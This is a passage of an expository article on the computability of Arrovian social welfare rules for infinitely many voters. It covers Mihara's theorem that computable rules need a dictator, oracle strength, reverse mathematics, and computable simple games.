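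To let programs handle a continuum, Lewis used only quantities that some program can approximate to any desired accuracy. The main conclusion was that representing a rational choice rule computably is different from carrying it out. If the menus and the numerical scores that represent the preferences are computable, then so is the set of best options on each menu. But there may be no single program that takes a description of any menu and finds the best options on it.

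A simple example, which is not Lewis's own, shows how this can happen. A shopper prefers any item to nothing and is indifferent among the items. Menu n always includes "nothing", and it also includes item s if program n, run on the input n, stops at exactly step s. Running program n on that input for s steps shows whether item s is on the menu. If the program never stops, the best choice is "nothing", and otherwise it is the one item available. For each menu, some program prints the right choice, but no single program does so for every menu, because it would solve the halting problem. The same distinction between "each" and "every" matters for dictators.

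Lewis developed this work in two 1985 articles, *On effectively computable realizations of choice functions* and *The minimum degree of recursively representable choice functions*. The anthology *Computable Economics* includes both among its "classics of computable choice theory". In *On Turing Degrees of Walrasian Models and a General Impossibility Result* (1987), Lewis derived Kramer's theorem as a special case and extended the approach to models of market equilibrium and games with several players.

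The 1985 results showed that ordinary models of rational choice are not computable. In the 1988 article, Lewis instead assumed that the rule is computable and asked what else must then be true of it. This was the right question to ask about Fishburn's theorem, but the published answer was too weak for finitely many alternatives and left out two necessary conditions. Mihara calls the article the closest predecessor of the theorem that a computable Arrovian rule must have a single dictator.

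Arrow had encouraged this kind of research. He read a draft of Lewis's 1981 report, and in 1986 he conjectured that the next step in economic analysis would be to assume computability more consistently. Kao, Ragupathy and colleagues write in *Noncomputability, unpredictability, undecidability & unsovability in economic & finance theories* that Lewis set out a comprehensive research programme that year and abandoned it a few years later, for reasons they have been unable to understand. The economist Marcel Richter, who had pointed Lewis to Kramer's result, later supervised the dissertation in which Mihara proved the stronger theorem.

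## Why must a computable rule for infinitely many voters have a dictator?

Lewis showed that each profile has a voter whose strict preferences prevail, but that voter may differ from one profile to another. In 1997 Mihara proved that a single voter must prevail in all of them, which makes that voter a dictator in Arrow's sense. The result applies to any Arrovian rule for infinitely many voters if, for each pair of alternatives, some program can compute the social preference from a description of the votes on that pair. The proof shows that anyone who could compute such a rule without a dictator could also solve the halting problem.

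### Describing infinitely many votes

As before, the voters are the whole numbers, and a profile is admissible if, for every pair of alternatives x and y, some program can decide which voters prefer x to y. There may be infinitely many alternatives.

With infinitely many alternatives, there are more admissible profiles than whole numbers, and so more profiles than finite descriptions. A program that took a description of the whole profile and returned the whole social ranking would therefore miss almost every profile, so Mihara rejects that approach. Under Independence, the social preference between x and y depends only on the votes on that pair. A program then needs only those votes as input, and they always have a finite description. Mihara suggests treating Independence as part of the computability requirement, since it limits how much information the rule can need.

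The description consists of three programs, though any two would be enough. One decides which voters prefer x to y, another decides which prefer y to x, and the third decides which are indifferent. Every program has a number, and a standard formula combines three numbers into one, so the whole population's vote on a pair becomes a single whole number that another program can take as input.

Infinitely many programs describe the same votes, because one can always add pointless steps to a program without changing its answers. A program that executes the rule must give the same result for all of them. This requirement is hard to meet because there is no general method for telling whether two programs describe the same coalition.

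### Pairwise Computability

A rule that satisfies Independence also satisfies *Pairwise Computability* if, for each pair x and y, there is a program that takes any correct description of the votes on that pair and outputs 1 if society prefers x to y and 0 otherwise.

Pairwise Computability is a weak condition because each pair of alternatives may have its own program, and nobody has to know which program belongs to which pair. For example, a rule could follow voter 0 and, whenever voter 0 is indifferent, use a fixed ranking of infinitely many alternatives that no program can compute. The program for any given pair can simply have built into it which of the two the fixed ranking places higher. The rule therefore satisfies Pairwise Computability, although no single program could apply it to every pair. Livson and Prokopenko likewise note that a computable voting method in this sense is not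 necessarily one that an algorithm can implement.

Mihara also defines *Strong Pairwise Computability*, which requires a single program to work for all pairs of alternatives. In the 1999 version of the definition, the program receives a description of the votes but not the names of the alternatives, so it can't treat one pair differently from another. The rule with the fallback ranking fails this condition because, when everyone is indifferent, it ranks the alternative that is higher in the fallback ranking above the lower one. The program would have to give different outputs depending on the order of the pair, but the description of the votes is the same in either order.

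Pairwise Computability also allows the program that executes the rule to output anything or run forever if the three programs contradict each other, or if one of them never produces an output for some voter. Such leniency makes a theorem about what programs can't do stronger, because a rule that fails the weak condition also fails any stronger one.

### From a voting rule to the halting problem

Suppose an Arrovian rule has no dictator and satisfies Pairwise Computability. Its decisive coalitions form a free ultrafilter on the computable coalitions, so every cofinite coalition is decisive. For any two alternatives x and y, let G be a program that computes the social preference between them.

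Now take any program e and run it on its own number, as in the definition of the set K. Let voter u prefer x to y if e has stopped within u steps, and y to x if it hasn't. Nobody is indifferent. These votes have a simple description:

- To decide whether voter u prefers x, run e for u steps and answer yes if it has stopped.
- To decide whether voter u prefers y, do the same and give the opposite answer.
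- To decide whether voter u is indifferent, always answer no.

One can write these instructions without knowing whether e ever stops. They produce an answer for every voter, because they run e for only a limited number of steps. Writing them is mechanical, so a program can do it for any e.

If e stops at step t, then voters 0 to t − 1 prefer y, and everyone from voter t onwards prefers x. The supporters of x are a cofinite coalition, so society prefers x and G outputs 1. If e never stops, every voter prefers y, so by Unanimity society prefers y and G outputs 0.

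So one could find out whether e ever stops by writing the description, giving it to G and reading the output. This would decide K, which no program can do. A rule that satisfies Unanimity, Independence and Pairwise Computability must therefore have a dictator.

Suppose, for example, that program e stops at step 1,000 and program f never stops. The votes based on them are:

| Voter | Votes based on e | Votes based on f |
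|---|---|---|
| 0 | y | y |
| 1 | y | y |
| 999 | y | y |
| 1,000 | **x** | y |
| 1,001 | **x** | y |
| All later voters | **x** | y |
| Society, with no dictator | **x** | y |

The first thousand votes are the same in both columns, but the social preference has to differ. If the program stopped at step one billion instead, the first billion votes would be the same. However many voters G looks up, the majority could still change later.

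A dictator removes this difficulty. If voter 5,000 is the dictator, society still prefers x in the column for e and y in the column for f. But for a program that stops at step 6,000, voter 5,000 prefers y, so society does too, although all but 6,000 people prefer x. The social preference now shows only whether the program stops within 5,000 steps, which anyone can find out by running it for that long.

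The proof uses votes on only one pair, but the theorem needs a third alternative. With two alternatives, a majority vote among voters 0, 1 and 2 satisfies Unanimity and Independence, is easy to compute and has no dictator. With three, those voters' preferences can form Condorcet's cycle, so majority vote no longer always yields a ranking. Roughly speaking, computability tends to make a rule depend on finitely many voters, and Arrow's theorem then makes one of them a dictator.

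### A dictator that no program can follow

The theorem doesn't work in reverse, because some dictatorships are uncomputable. Mihara gives examples of both a computable and an uncomputable dictatorship. In the computable one, society's ranking is always identical to voter 0's. To find out whether society prefers x to y, a program takes the instructions for deciding who prefers x and applies them to voter 0. The same program works for every pair, so this rule satisfies even Strong Pairwise Computability.

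In the other example, society follows voter 0's strict preferences. When voter 0 is indifferent between x and y, a free ultrafilter breaks the tie, and society prefers x to y if the coalition that prefers x to y is large. Voter 0 is still a dictator by Arrow's definition, which concerns only strict preferences.

No program can execute this rule. Let voter 0 be indifferent between x and y, and let everyone else vote according to whether program e has stopped, as before. If e stops, all but finitely many voters prefer x, so the tie-breaker ranks x above y. If e never stops, everyone except voter 0 prefers y, so the tie-breaker ranks y above x. A program that executed the rule would again decide K.

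The difficulty comes entirely from ties. A coalition is decisive under this rule exactly when it contains voter 0, which is easy to check. Mihara proves that an Arrovian rule has a dictator if and only if some program can tell, given instructions for deciding who belongs to a coalition, whether that coalition is decisive. As Eastaugh observes, the rule itself can then be harder to compute than its family of decisive coalitions. If voters were never indifferent, the two kinds of dictatorship would be the same, because the dictator's ranking would settle every pair of options.

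Tanaka (2008), in *Mathematical Studies of Social Choice Theory I*, finds the same division for social choice functions, which pick a winner instead of producing a ranking. With finitely many voters, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a function has a dictator if at least three alternatives can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting a preference. For an infinite population, Tanaka uses a different definition of computability, "type two", which applies to machines that read endless inputs, and finds that the functions are computable exactly when there is a dictator.

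Tanaka also shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether an Arrovian rule for an infinite population has a dictator, and that this result is equivalent to the undecidability of the halting problem. This doesn't conflict with Mihara's theorem, which implies that any rule satisfying Pairwise Computability has a dictator. The question remains only for rules that haven't been shown to satisfy that condition.

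### Malformed descriptions

Some sets of three programs don't describe any possible vote. Two of the programs might both include voter 7, all three might exclude voter 7, or one might run forever when asked about voter 12. Pairwise Computability doesn't cover such inputs, so a planner who received one by mistake could act on a meaningless result. Mihara therefore considers two stricter conditions. *Computability A* requires the program that executes the rule to output 2, as an error signal, whenever the description is malformed. *Computability B* requires it to give no output in that case.

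No rule that satisfies Independence meets either condition, not even the dictatorship of voter 0 or the rule that ranks every pair of alternatives as tied.

To see why, suppose a program meets Computability B. We can then list exactly the well-formed descriptions by running the program on every possible input in rotation, as when listing K, and printing each input for which it gives an answer. (A program that meets Computability A would give the same list if we left out the inputs marked 2.) From this list we can extract a list of all programs that decide a coalition, meaning they answer yes or no for every voter, because any such program appears in a well-formed description, together with its opposite and a program that always answers no.

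But no program can produce such a list. Mihara proves this with fairly advanced computability theory, though a simpler argument is enough. If a program could list P0, P1, P2 and so on, we could define a coalition that includes voter n exactly when Pn excludes voter n. We could decide whether voter n belongs to this coalition by generating the list as far as Pn and running Pn on n. So some program on the list, say P40, would decide this coalition. But then P40 would include voter 40 exactly when it excludes voter 40, which is a contradiction.

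This failure occurs before a rule combines any preferences, and it affects good and bad rules alike, so it is no argument for or against dictators. Mihara uses it to defend Pairwise Computability as the sensible standard, since a condition that even the simplest dictatorship fails can't distinguish between rules. The proposed safeguard is for planners to process only descriptions they can prove to be well formed. No algorithm can prove this for every well-formed description, but planners may decline any they can't verify.

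The safeguard doesn't weaken the main theorem. The descriptions in the theorem's proof run program e for a fixed number of steps, so they obviously always give an answer, and exactly one of the three answers is obviously yes. A planner could go further and require people to write all descriptions in a restricted programming language where every loop has a limit fixed in advance, so that every program stops. The descriptions based on the halting problem can be written in that language, so the proof would still work.

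### Does the result depend on how the votes are described?

Every coalition in the proof is either finite or cofinite. If program e stops at step 1,000, the supporters of x are everyone from voter 1,000 onwards, and a planner who received the votes in that form could see at once that almost everyone prefers x. The difficulty is that the planner instead receives the instructions "run e for u steps", which describe the same coalition without showing how large it is.

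Eastaugh gives two examples that illustrate this point, although he presents them for another purpose. The first is a society whose observable coalitions are the finite and cofinite ones, listed so that a program can tell which are which. The rule that always adopts the cofinite coalition's preference is computable and has no dictator. The second society starts from a program that lists the members of the halting problem. For each number n, it has a coalition of every voter v such that n is listed before stage v. It also has every one-person coalition, and whatever can be formed from all of these by combining them and taking complements. A computer can generate this entire society, but any Arrovian rule for it without a dictator could be used to solve the halting problem.

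The coalitions in the second society are also all finite or cofinite, since each of the basic ones is empty, cofinite or a single person. The two societies therefore have the same coalitions and the same free ultrafilter, because there is only one on this family. They differ only in how the coalitions are listed. So "uncomputable" in Mihara's theorem applies to a rule together with a format for its input, and a sufficiently informative format can make the rule computable.

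A planner can't always avoid the theorem by choosing a different format for the votes. If the planner predicts the preferences of future people with a computer model, the model is itself a description of the kind Mihara uses. It gives any particular person's preference, but not a summary of the whole infinite population. No general method can produce that summary from the model, because for the votes in the proof the summary would reveal whether e stops. Polling voters one at a time would give the planner even less information, since a description already allows the planner to look up any voter.

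### Approximate answers and unusual votes

Mihara assumes exact, deterministic computation, and Pairwise Computability requires the right answer for every well-formed description. A planner might accept some wrong answers instead, for example by running program e for a million steps and assuming that it will never stop if it hasn't by then. On the votes in the proof, this amounts to copying the preference of voter 1,000,000, who is then in effect a dictator, at least for those votes. It also gives the wrong result for every program that takes more than a million steps to stop.

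Any program for an Arrovian rule without a dictator must give a wrong answer, or no answer, on infinitely many descriptions. If it failed on only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that computes the rule exactly, which is impossible. Making random choices doesn't help if the program must be right more than half the time on each description, because an ordinary program could work through the possible sequences of coin flips until one answer had more than half of the probability, and then output that answer. The theorem doesn't establish how often mistakes would occur on the votes a planner is likely to encounter, and a program that failed only on contrived cases might still be usable.

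People's preferences can depend on what others have discovered by a certain time, so the votes in the proof, which depend on whether a program has stopped, are less contrived than they look. Suppose a computer searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, taking one step per generation, and each generation prefers policy x to policy y only if the search has already succeeded. If the search succeeds in the thousandth generation, all but finitely many generations prefer x. A rule without a dictator therefore has to rank the two policies according to whether the search will ever succeed. No program can do this correctly for all such searches, although mathematicians may know the answer for a particular conjecture.

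Eastaugh's second society shows that a planner can't avoid the result just by excluding most describable profiles. That society lacks many computable coalitions, including the even-numbered voters, yet every computable Arrovian rule for it has a dictator. Any exclusion that works has to deal with votes that change once, at a time nobody can predict, and these are among the simplest votes an infinite population could cast.

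### Arrow's conclusion and Hayek's planner

Mihara reads the theorem as re-establishing Arrow's negative result for a countably infinite population and as severely limiting Fishburn's way around it "on practical grounds". The theorem doesn't refute Fishburn's proof that rules without a dictator exist. That proof still shows that Arrow's conditions are consistent for such a population, but someone who wants a rule to use can't rely on it.

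Mihara also connects the theorem with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the main problem for a central planner is that knowledge is dispersed among many people. Hayek thought economists trivialized the problem by assuming that one mind already has all the data. Mihara's planner, human or machine, has all the data in a complete and correct description of everyone's votes, but still can't compute a social preference that meets Arrow's conditions without a dictator. Mihara concludes that this strengthens Hayek's thesis that centralized decision-making is difficult, since even the trivialized problem has no solution.

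The theorem adds a difficulty that better data can't remove. But it gives much less support to Hayek's preference for markets over planning, because the proof doesn't depend on the planner being central. A single program can simulate any network of computers that exchange messages, so the theorem also applies to decentralized algorithms. Markets avoid the theorem in the sense that they don't try to rank all alternatives for every possible profile, but a central planner could give up that aim too.

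## How much uncomputable information would a rule without a dictator need?

No program can carry out an Arrovian rule for infinitely many voters unless the rule has a dictator. But some uncomputable problems are harder than others. Logicians usually compare them by supposing that a program could look up the correct answers to one uncomputable problem, then asking what else the program could compute. For voting, this method shows how much uncomputable information a planner would need to carry out a rule without a dictator, and whether the planner could use provisional answers and correct them later.

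### The halting oracle and the finiteness oracle

An *oracle* is an imaginary table of correct answers to a question that no program can settle in every case. A program with an oracle can look up finitely many entries in the table during any one computation. Oracles are useful for comparing how hard problems are. If a program with an oracle for problem A could solve problem B, then B is no harder than A.

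The *halting oracle* lists, for every program, whether it ever stops. With this oracle, a single lookup would have settled Fermat's last theorem.

A program accepts an input if it eventually stops on that input. The *finiteness oracle* lists, for every program, whether it accepts only finitely many inputs. This is harder to determine than whether a program halts on a given input. With the halting oracle, one can find out whether a program accepts any input above 1,000, because another program could search for such an input and stop when it found one. One can then check 1,001, 1,002 and so on. If the program accepts only finitely many inputs, the answer is eventually "no", which proves that the number is finite. If it accepts infinitely many, the answer is always "yes", so the checks never end.

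In the other direction, the finiteness oracle solves the halting problem. To find out whether program e stops, we can write a program that ignores its input and runs e. The new program accepts every input if e stops and none if it doesn't, so one lookup is enough. Logicians write ∅′ for the halting oracle and ∅″ for an oracle that solves the halting problem for programs that can use ∅′. The finiteness oracle is equivalent to ∅″.

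### Building a rule from a list of coalitions

The explicit rule without a dictator that Mihara published in 1999 comes from a step-by-step construction. It goes through a list of all computable coalitions in order and keeps each one whose overlap with all those already kept is infinite. Suppose, for illustration, that the list begins like this:

| Coalition | Overlap with all those kept so far | Decision |
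|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | Even numbers | Keep |
| Multiples of three | Multiples of six | Keep |
| Odd numbers | Nobody | Reject |
| Everyone from voter 1,000 on | Multiples of six from 1,002 on | Keep |
| Square numbers | 1,296, 1,764, 2,304, ... | Keep |

Society prefers x to y exactly when the coalition of voters who prefer x to y is one of those kept. If the even-numbered voters prefer x and the odd-numbered voters prefer y, society prefers x.

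The kept coalitions form a free ultrafilter. The construction never keeps a finite coalition, because its overlap with any other coalition is finite. It never keeps both a coalition and its complement, because they have no members in common. It also never rejects both. If it rejects the odd numbers, for example, then all but finitely many members of the current overlap are even, so the even numbers pass the test whenever they come up. Each coalition appears on the list many times, because many programs decide it, but the result is the same each time.

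Mihara describes this as making the "invisible dictator" more visible, and the example shows what such a dictator looks like. After five entries, the voters who belong to every kept coalition are those whose numbers are squares of multiples of six, starting at 1,296. Only 161 of the first million voters are in this coalition, yet society follows it whenever all its members agree. The decisive coalitions get even sparser as the list continues.

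The rule is explicit but still arbitrary. If the odd numbers came before the even numbers on the list, the construction would keep the odd numbers and reject the even ones. The list's actual order depends on how one numbers programs, which has nothing to do with the voters.

### What the oracle has to supply

This rule needs the finiteness oracle for two purposes. The first is to list exactly those programs that decide a coalition, which no ordinary program can do. To check program e with the oracle, we can write a second program that accepts the number m once e has answered for every voter from 0 to m. The second program accepts infinitely many inputs exactly when e answers for every voter.

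The other purpose is to test whether each overlap is infinite. Given a description of the people who prefer x to y, the planner tests each coalition on the list in turn and stops at the one described. That coalition is always on the list, so the procedure ends after finitely many lookups. Mihara proves that the finiteness oracle is therefore enough, and that one program works for every pair of alternatives. The program needs only a way to list the people who prefer x, not the whole description of the votes.

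Mihara warns against reading this as a way to compute the rule. No algorithm can always tell from a program describing a coalition whether the coalition is finite or infinite. Assuming that a planner can tell may seem harmless, because economists often assume that people can sort things into broad classes without identifying each one exactly. Mihara leaves it to philosophers whether a human could do what an algorithm can't, but sees no strong case for supposing that anyone always could. The theorem is useful for comparing how hard different rules are to carry out.

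### The halting oracle is not enough

Mihara left open whether the halting oracle would be enough for some rule without a dictator, and proved a negative result only for a more demanding task. There, the planner receives a program that lists the supporters of x and must give an answer exactly when the listed coalition is computable. The halting oracle can't identify which of these programs list a computable coalition. An ordinary rule only has to be right about valid descriptions, so this result doesn't settle the question.

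Eastaugh still described the question as open in February 2024, and no answer seems to have been published since. The following unpublished argument shows that the halting oracle is not enough. It uses the same trick as the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, but one level higher.

We can number all the programs that may use the halting oracle. An ordinary computer can't run them properly, but it can approximate them. In the *s-step approximation* of one of these programs, the computer runs the first s ordinary programs for s steps each and assumes that any still running will never stop. It then runs the oracle program for up to s steps, using these provisional answers in place of the oracle's.

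Each number n defines a vote between x and y. Voter s prefers x if the s-step approximation to program n, run on the input n, outputs 0, and prefers y otherwise. Any voter's preference can be computed in a finite number of steps, so the vote for each n has a valid description, which a program can write when given n.

Suppose, for example, that program n takes only a few steps. It looks up whether ordinary programs 7 and 9 ever stop, and outputs 0 if program 7 does and program 9 doesn't. Otherwise it outputs 1. In fact program 7 stops at step 500 and program 9 at step 2,000, so the correct output is 1. The votes are:

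| Voters | Program 7 | Program 9 | Approximate output | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 499 | Still running | Still running | None or 1 | y |
| 500 to 1,999 | Stopped | Still running | 0 | **x** |
| 2,000 onwards | Stopped | Stopped | 1 | y |

The votes change twice and then settle. They also settle whenever program n stops with the real oracle, because the program looks up only finitely many entries and, from some step onwards, the provisional table is right about all of them. So if the true output is 0, all but finitely many voters prefer x, and if it is 1, all but finitely many prefer y. In either case, a rule without a dictator gives society the same preference as those voters.

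Now suppose that a program with the halting oracle could carry out such a rule for x and y. We could then write a program that takes any number n, works out the social preference in vote n, and outputs 1 if society prefers x and 0 if it doesn't. This program also uses the halting oracle, so it has a number, k. Consider vote k:

- If program k outputs 1 on the input k, nearly everyone prefers y in vote k, so society prefers y. But then program k should have output 0.
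- If it outputs 0, nearly everyone prefers x, so society prefers x. But then it should have output 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no program with the halting oracle can carry out the rule. The argument applies to every Arrovian rule without a dictator on the computable coalitions, even if each pair of alternatives has its own program.

The 1997 theorem's proof shows that anyone who could carry out such a rule could solve the halting problem. The rule therefore contains strictly more information than the halting oracle, and the finiteness oracle is enough for at least one such rule. Neither argument rules out that an oracle of intermediate strength would be enough. The contradiction can't be repeated for the finiteness oracle, because ordinary voters can't approximate it in the same way. If a program has accepted 40 inputs after s steps, that doesn't show whether it will accept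 infinitely many, and provisional guesses may never settle.

### Revising each answer finitely often

The *limit lemma* gives the result about the halting oracle a more practical meaning. By this theorem, a program with the halting oracle can answer a question in every case exactly when an ordinary program can answer it by trial and error. A trial-and-error program gives a provisional answer, may change it any finite number of times, and eventually settles on the right one, though it doesn't have to indicate when it has settled.

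For one direction of the lemma, we use the halting oracle to find out whether a trial-and-error program will ever change its answer after a given time. This works because another program can run it and halt if the answer changes. We check later and later times until we find one after which the answer never changes, and read off the answer. For the other direction, an ordinary program can use the s-step approximations described above for larger and larger s.

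So even a planner who can revise each social preference any finite number of times can't carry out an Arrovian rule without a dictator. This limit is stronger than the 1997 theorem, which assumed that the first answer was final. In that theorem's proof, people prefer x to y only after program e has stopped. Trial and error handles these votes with one revision, because the planner can start by ranking y above x and switch if e stops.

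The new votes are harder because they can change direction many times. A planner that follows the most recent voters will eventually give the right answer if the votes settle. But if program n never stops with the real oracle, the votes may switch forever, and the planner's answer would switch with them, while the rule still requires a definite social preference. For any trial-and-error method, the argument above produces a vote on which the method settles on the wrong answer or never settles. There must be infinitely many such votes, because a table could correct any finite number of failures.

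An AI system could be designed to act on its best current estimate of what an infinite population prefers and to correct that estimate as it learns more. If its target is a rule of this kind, the system can't be sure of reaching the right ranking of even a single pair of options, no matter how long it runs.

### Describing an ultrafilter without being able to use it

A result by Lempp, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Maximal Towers and Ultrafilter Bases in Computability Theory*, may seem to contradict this. They study sequences of computable sets in which each set contains all but finitely many members of the next. Such a sequence is an *ultrafilter base* if, for every computable set, some set in the sequence lies either inside it or outside it, apart from finitely many members. An ultrafilter base therefore determines which side is large in every computable division of the voters, much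 as the shrinking overlaps in Mihara's construction do.

Lempp and colleagues prove that an oracle can compute an ultrafilter base exactly when it is "high", meaning that a program using it can compute a function that eventually outgrows every computable function. The halting oracle is high, so it can compute an ultrafilter base. They also show that, for one such base, an ordinary program can list every pair of a number and a set in the sequence where the set does not contain the number.

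But computing a base only means deciding, for any n and any voter, whether the voter belongs to the nth set. To carry out a voting rule, a planner also has to find a set in the sequence whose members almost all support x or almost all don't. Checking this involves infinitely many voters, and the halting oracle can't always do it.

Lempp and colleagues themselves prove a related limit. No single program using the halting oracle can find, for every number n, an ordinary program that decides the nth set in an ultrafilter base. Their proof also builds an ordinary computation from guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. If a program using the halting oracle could find these deciding programs, an ordinary program could guess them and generate a new sequence in which each set differs from the corresponding original set by only finitely many numbers. The new sequence would also be an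 ultrafilter base, but no ordinary program can generate one.

### Which axioms do the theorems need?

Another way to measure what a rule without a dictator requires is to ask which axioms are needed to prove that it exists. In *reverse mathematics*, which studies such questions, one starts from a weak system of axioms and finds what must be added to prove a given theorem. If the theorem in turn implies the added axiom, no weaker axiom would have been enough.

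The usual starting point is the system RCA₀, which roughly corresponds to computable mathematics. It includes basic arithmetic and a limited form of induction, and it guarantees the existence of only those sets that a program can decide, possibly with the help of sets already given. Eastaugh shows that RCA₀ is enough to prove Arrow's theorem, and so is *primitive recursive arithmetic*, a weaker system that philosophers often identify with purely finite reasoning. Distrust of infinite sets is therefore not a reason to reject the theorem. He conjectures that a still weaker system would be enough, because the numbers in the proof grow only exponentially.

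Fishburn's theorem, by contrast, is equivalent over RCA₀ to an axiom called *arithmetical comprehension* when restricted to the "countable societies" that Eastaugh considers. The restricted theorem is that every infinite society of this kind has an Arrovian rule without a dictator. In a countable society, the voters, coalitions and profiles can each be listed in a sequence. The coalitions must include each individual alone, the complement of any coalition, and the union and overlap of any two. The profiles must include enough combinations of rankings for the Kirman–Sondermann proof to work, which is a much weaker requirement than including every possible profile.

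Arithmetical comprehension guarantees the existence of any set of whole numbers that can be defined using arithmetic and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". One example is the halting problem, the set of programs for which there is a number of steps after which the program stops. Another is the set of programs that accept only finitely many inputs, meaning that there is a number m such that, for every number v larger than m, the program doesn't accept v. RCA₀ can't prove that these uncomputable sets exist, because its axioms would still hold if only computable sets existed.

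The proof of Fishburn's theorem from this axiom goes through the coalitions in order, choosing either the coalition or its complement each time. The possible choices form a branching tree. Arithmetical comprehension lets us remove every branch on which the overlap of the chosen coalitions is finite. The remaining tree is still infinite, because finitely many finite groups can't make up an infinite population. It therefore has an infinite path, and the coalitions chosen along that path are the large ones.

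For the converse, arithmetical comprehension is known to follow if the set of values of h exists for every function h that assigns a different whole number to each whole number. To show that a rule without a dictator gives this set, take any such h and, for each n, form the coalition of voters v such that h takes the value n at some number below v. If n is a value of h, the coalition contains every voter from some point on, and the rule treats it as large. Otherwise the coalition is empty, and the rule treats it as small. The rule therefore determines exactly which numbers are values of h.

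This puts Fishburn's theorem for countable societies on the same level as some standard results in mathematics, including the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which says that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. Eastaugh notes that this is far less non-constructive than relying on the axiom of choice. Few mathematicians would object to it, but a planner still can't compute the sets involved. Ruling out every finite group of would-be dictators, instead of only a single dictator, doesn't require any stronger axioms.

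### Computable societies with uncomputable rules

The equivalence covers all countable societies together, but some need much less uncomputable information than others. A few have computable rules without a dictator. Eastaugh builds another society by applying the construction in the last proof to a program that lists the members of the halting problem, and in that society every rule without a dictator solves the halting problem. This result improves on the 1997 theorem because the society is much simpler than Mihara's framework, which includes every computable coalition.

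The halting oracle provides enough information for a rule without a dictator in Eastaugh's society. Every coalition in that society can be built from individuals and the coalitions in that construction by taking finitely many overlaps and complements. The oracle can be used to determine which of those basic coalitions are large, and this determines which of the other coalitions are large. Eastaugh calls the result "easy" for this reason and asks more precisely how uncomputable such rules must be.

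In the argument about the halting oracle, the supporters of x in vote n form a computable coalition, and one program can generate these coalitions for every n. Together with the individuals, these coalitions produce another computable society of Eastaugh's kind. The same contradiction shows that the halting oracle isn't enough to carry out any rule without a dictator in this society. The finiteness oracle is more than enough, because by the low basis theorem, a standard result about infinite trees, the society has a rule without a dictator that one could carry out with an oracle strictly weaker than the finiteness oracle.

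### Finding out whether a rule has a dictator

Tanaka asks how hard it is to tell whether a given rule has a dictator. In ordinary logic, every rule either has one or doesn't. In constructive mathematics, that statement needs an argument, because a proof of "A or B" has to provide a way of finding out which is true.

Tanaka uses one test for each individual. In the test for individual i, i ranks x above y above z, and everyone else ranks z above x above y. Everybody prefers x to y, so society does too. Society must then rank x above z or z above y. If it ranks x above z, i has prevailed against everyone else and is a dictator. If it ranks z above y, everyone else has prevailed against i. The test's result is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The rule has a dictator exactly when a 1 appears in the resulting infinite sequence.

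This connects the problem to the *limited principle of omniscience*, or LPO, which says that every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s either contains a 1 or is all 0s. Constructive mathematicians don't accept LPO because there is no general method for telling which is true. Such a method would solve the halting problem, since one could write 0 for each step a program is still running and 1 once it has stopped.

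Tanaka concludes that the statement "every Arrovian rule for an infinite society has a dictator or has none" is equivalent to LPO and therefore non-constructive. He concludes the same about functions that pick a single winner and that no coalition can manipulate by misreporting its preferences.

The proof shows that LPO implies the statement about dictators, but its argument for the converse has a gap. That argument uses only sequences that come from voting rules, whereas LPO is about all sequences. To cover a sequence of 0s, it would need a rule without a dictator, which constructive mathematics doesn't provide. In the Russian school of constructive mathematics, which treats every function as computable, the equivalence fails because the statement about dictators is true and LPO is false. The statement is true there because the reasoning behind the 1997 theorem shows that a rule can't lack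 a dictator, and the school's principles then allow one to find the dictator by running the tests in order.

LPO still gives a useful upper limit on the difficulty of checking for a dictator. If a program can generate a sequence, the halting oracle can decide whether it contains a 1, as LPO requires, by determining whether a search for a 1 would stop. The oracle can therefore determine whether a rule has a dictator if a program can compute the rule's results on Tanaka's tests. Mihara's rule meets this condition because individual i loses every test, so checking that the rule has no dictator is easier than carrying it out.

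## Can computability be regained by restricting the votes or weakening the rule?

Mihara's 1997 theorem assumes that a rule handles every vote a program can describe and always produces a complete and transitive social ranking. If we drop either assumption, some computable rules have no dictator.

### Votes with finitely many exceptions

The simplest case is Eastaugh's society in which all but finitely many voters agree on every pair of alternatives. The description of a vote lists the exceptions, as in "everyone prefers x to y except voters 3, 17 and 204". The rule that follows the general view has no dictator, and it is computable because the planner only has to look up a voter after the last exception, such as voter 205.

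The restriction excludes every disagreement that lasts forever, such as a split between even- and odd-numbered voters or dissent by one voter in every million. Kumabe and Mihara (2007), in *Computability of simple games*, reject it because it leaves out too many interesting coalitions. The exceptions still have no influence in the votes that remain.

Eastaugh calls this society the "natural minimal example", and larger ones are possible. Suppose we also allow votes in which, after finitely many exceptions, a pattern repeats forever, provided that the description gives the pattern's length and starting point. The split between even and odd voters is a pattern of length two. To compare x and y, the planner picks any multiple of the pattern's length that lies beyond the exceptions and follows the voter with that number. All such voters agree about x and y, so the choice doesn't affect the result.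 If the pattern for x and y has length two and the one for y and z has length three, the planner can follow the same voter for both comparisons, using any sufficiently large multiple of six, so the social ranking is transitive.

This rule is also an Arrovian rule without a dictator, and it is easy to compute. But when the even-numbered voters all disagree with the odd-numbered ones, it arbitrarily follows the even-numbered voters every time. Society prefers x even if the only voters who do are those whose numbers are multiples of a million. The rule also can't handle a vote that changes at a time nobody can state in advance.

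### Winning coalitions instead of rankings

The other option is to let social preferences be intransitive. A *simple game* is a list of winning coalitions, and society prefers x to y if all the members of some winning coalition do. In a majority vote among voters 0, 1 and 2, for example, the winning coalitions are those that contain at least two of the three. A free ultrafilter is also a simple game. Any simple game with a winning coalition satisfies Unanimity and Independence, but the social preferences it produces may form a cycle.

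A simple game is computable if a program can determine whether any coalition wins, given instructions for deciding who belongs to it. Mihara (2004), in *Nonanonymity and sensitivity of computable simple games*, also considers giving the program only a way to list the coalition's members. Under that definition even a dictatorship is uncomputable, because the program may wait forever for the dictator to appear on the list.

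Mihara showed that a game is computable if its results depend only on some fixed, finite group of voters, but left open whether any other games are. Kumabe and Mihara then worked out exactly which games are computable. In such a game, each coalition has a number k such that any other coalition with the same members among the first k voters has the same result. In a majority vote among voters 0, 1 and 2, k can be 2 if the coalition includes both or neither of the first two voters. Otherwise k must be at least 3.

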